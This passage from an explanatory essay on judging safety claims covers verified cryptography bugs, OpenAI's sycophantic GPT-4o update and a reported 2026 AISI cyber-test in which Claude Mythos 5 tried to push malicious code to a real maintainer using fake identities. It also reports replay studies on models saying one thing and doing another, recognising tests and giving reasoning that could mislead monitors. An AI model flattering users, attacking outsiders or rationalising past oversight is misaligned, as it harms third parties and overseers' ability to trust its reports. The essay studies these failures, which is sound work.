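He also gave figures for an older library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of unverified code connect the library to particular platforms. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the connecting code, which makes up about 1.3% of the total. Like the failures at the water plants, the known bugs are concentrated in a small part of the code, and somebody who knows which part can check it first.

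This record is useful because it comes from a long-used library that wasn't picked for its failures. However, it includes only the bugs that somebody noticed, and an error in a specification is easy to miss if everyone assumes the proofs have ruled it out. Kobeissi's four findings came from a deliberate search.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. Both projects had the same types of failure, but they differed considerably in how systematically they documented the limits of the proofs, whether they re-ran the proofs automatically as the code changed, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. Bhargavan says his projects do re-run their proofs before accepting a change. Since both libraries had these failures, an exact statement of what is proved is more useful to a user than the label "verified".

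### An update that users liked

OpenAI's reviewers knew about *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to try too hard to please, but their formal tests did not check for it. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on a Friday and began to withdraw it the following Monday.

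Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time and discouraged it in its published rules for model behaviour. Some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the review.

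Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none had explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good results, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

Passing a test that doesn't measure sycophancy gives little or no evidence that the model is free of it. A good result in the user trial may even have been evidence of sycophancy, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 updates are sycophantic, and that users approve 90 of those and 540 of the other 900. Then 90 of the 630 approved updates are sycophantic, or 14%, compared with 10% of all updates. Approval is less likely for an update that isn't sycophantic than for one that is (a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67), so it should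 make an assessor slightly less confident of safety.

Suppose that testers feel something is off in half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the others, regardless of what users think. Among the approved updates, they would flag 45 sycophantic ones and 54 others, so a flagged update would have a 45% chance of being sycophantic even though it did well in the trial. The real figures may be quite different. OpenAI did not report how often its testers feel the same way about harmless updates, so one failure is not enough to show how much weight their impressions deserve. If testers flagged half of all updates, sycophantic or not, a flag would not change the chance that an update is sycophantic.

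The cause also shows why assessors should check changes together as well as one at a time. OpenAI had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including one that rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, which it now knows is a hazard, to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence is impressions and the measured results look good. That promise might help with a hazard that nobody has yet thought to measure.

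### What a model says and what it does

An assessor might ask an AI system whether it would be wrong to harm a stranger, and take a yes as some assurance that the system won't do so. Researchers had an unusual chance to examine this inference after a security test went wrong in July 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the conditions were deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which attempted 43 in total.

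In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an outside software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the maintainer refused the code and that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It also reports that the instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, making the task very difficult or impossible to complete by permitted means.

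The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character who was part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, removed some misleading wording, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

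The researchers let the model continue its task from each version of the summary, in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task. With about four clarifications, the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore had a much larger effect on the model's behavior than the facts that made the attack wrong.

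Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in these replays, yet it gave the same answer about harm as models that often did. An assessor could not have used the answer to tell them apart, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. If a model had instead seen nothing wrong with the attack, its answer would have been informative and alarming. A model's stated attitudes can therefore give reason for worry more easily than for reassurance.

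Interviews can also show what a model is able to recognise. If Mythos 5 had been unable to tell that the maintainer was real, better information might have solved the problem. Its answers show that it could tell, at least when someone asked. But the model's owner needs to know how it acts during a long and frustrating task, where the risk differs from the risk in answering a question. A driver may pass a written test on speed limits and still speed when late for work. Similarly, a low rate of bad answers puts no limit on the rate of bad actions.

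Anthropic's replays suggest that timing matters. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. This fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays without an edit and in 5% with a similar one. Anthropic suggested that the model develops "momentum". This fits AISI's result, since AISI added its clarifications when the model was about to submit the code. Both sets of replays simulated the responses from other computers, so neither reproduces the original conditions exactly.

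The reasoning that a model writes down before it acts may be no better evidence than its answers in an interview. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked about the maintainer, and all 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often treated ordinary signs that the maintainer used AI tools as evidence of simulation. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. A preliminary look at Mythos 5's private reasoning showed similar patterns.

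A reader of such reasoning sees selected evidence, as the operator did when a developer published only favourable tests. Järviniemi and colleagues mention a separate incident in which one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's invalid reasoning made the conduct look acceptable. They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

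They also put eight models through 100 other simulated security tests and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They then examined the models' reasoning in the runs where the model made no attempt.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
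| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at 0% give different assurances. GPT-5.5 mostly said it had met or expected practical obstacles, so a user who gives it better tools has less reason to rely on its record. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, which is more encouraging if its stated reasons are its real ones.

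The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The improvement may come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both, and we can't tell which from the rates alone. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

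### Writing down the assumptions

Someone who knows about the July test can use it to judge an assurance only if she can see where the assurance depends on a model's behavior in long tasks. A *safety case* is meant to let her see this. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and several AI developers have since committed to producing them or similar documents.

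Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would train the system by having it debate another AI system, with humans judging the results, in a game designed to make honesty the best strategy. The argument has four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play.
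2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues also state what their argument assumes. The system must not avoid winning strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. It must be impossible for either side to win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find, and the human judgments must be reliable enough. They say that they don't yet know how to secure the first condition, and that nobody can currently make a strong argument from their sketch. A reader who knows of a systematic bias in the judges can see at once that the bias threatens the second claim.

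Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies a comparable structure to models the company has built. Its fourth claim about misaligned models is that the expected harm from undiscovered severe faults that appear only in some contexts is low. Its listed limitations include the possibilities that such faults are more harmful and harder to find than the company expects, and that models recognise tests more often than it believes. AISI's findings are directly relevant to both possibilities.

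The seventh claim is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. The designers of Castle Bravo would have needed a similar claim, and more evidence about lithium-6 would not have supported it. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. After the July test, a reader has reason to give little weight to a model's favourable opinion of its own safety, though any specific error the model points out is worth checking.

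In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialise in conventional safety engineering, object that AI researchers use safety cases mostly to support the decision to release a finished system. They say that such a case presents the system as safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it. In aviation, by contrast, engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards at the start and keep revising the case until they retire the system. Otherwise, they warn, the case may become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision.

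The GPT-4o update supports their criticism. When OpenAI decided to reward thumbs-up ratings, an analyst who asked what could go wrong might well have thought of flattery. By the time the finished model reached the review, the only sign of the problem was a vague impression among some testers. The criticism applies less well to the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, because the sketch's main evidence is a theory of how the training method shapes the system. Starting early also doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the right hazard. Bravo's designers made careful decisions about the fuel long before the test, but they failed to account for how most of it would behave.

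Feakins and colleagues also discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that writing safety cases has bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's worry is still serious when the same company writes the case and wants to release the system, because its staff may stop looking for risks once the argument seems complete. Recording objections helps only if somebody can act on them. At OpenAI, the people deciding on the launch knew about the testers' doubts but went ahead because users liked the update.
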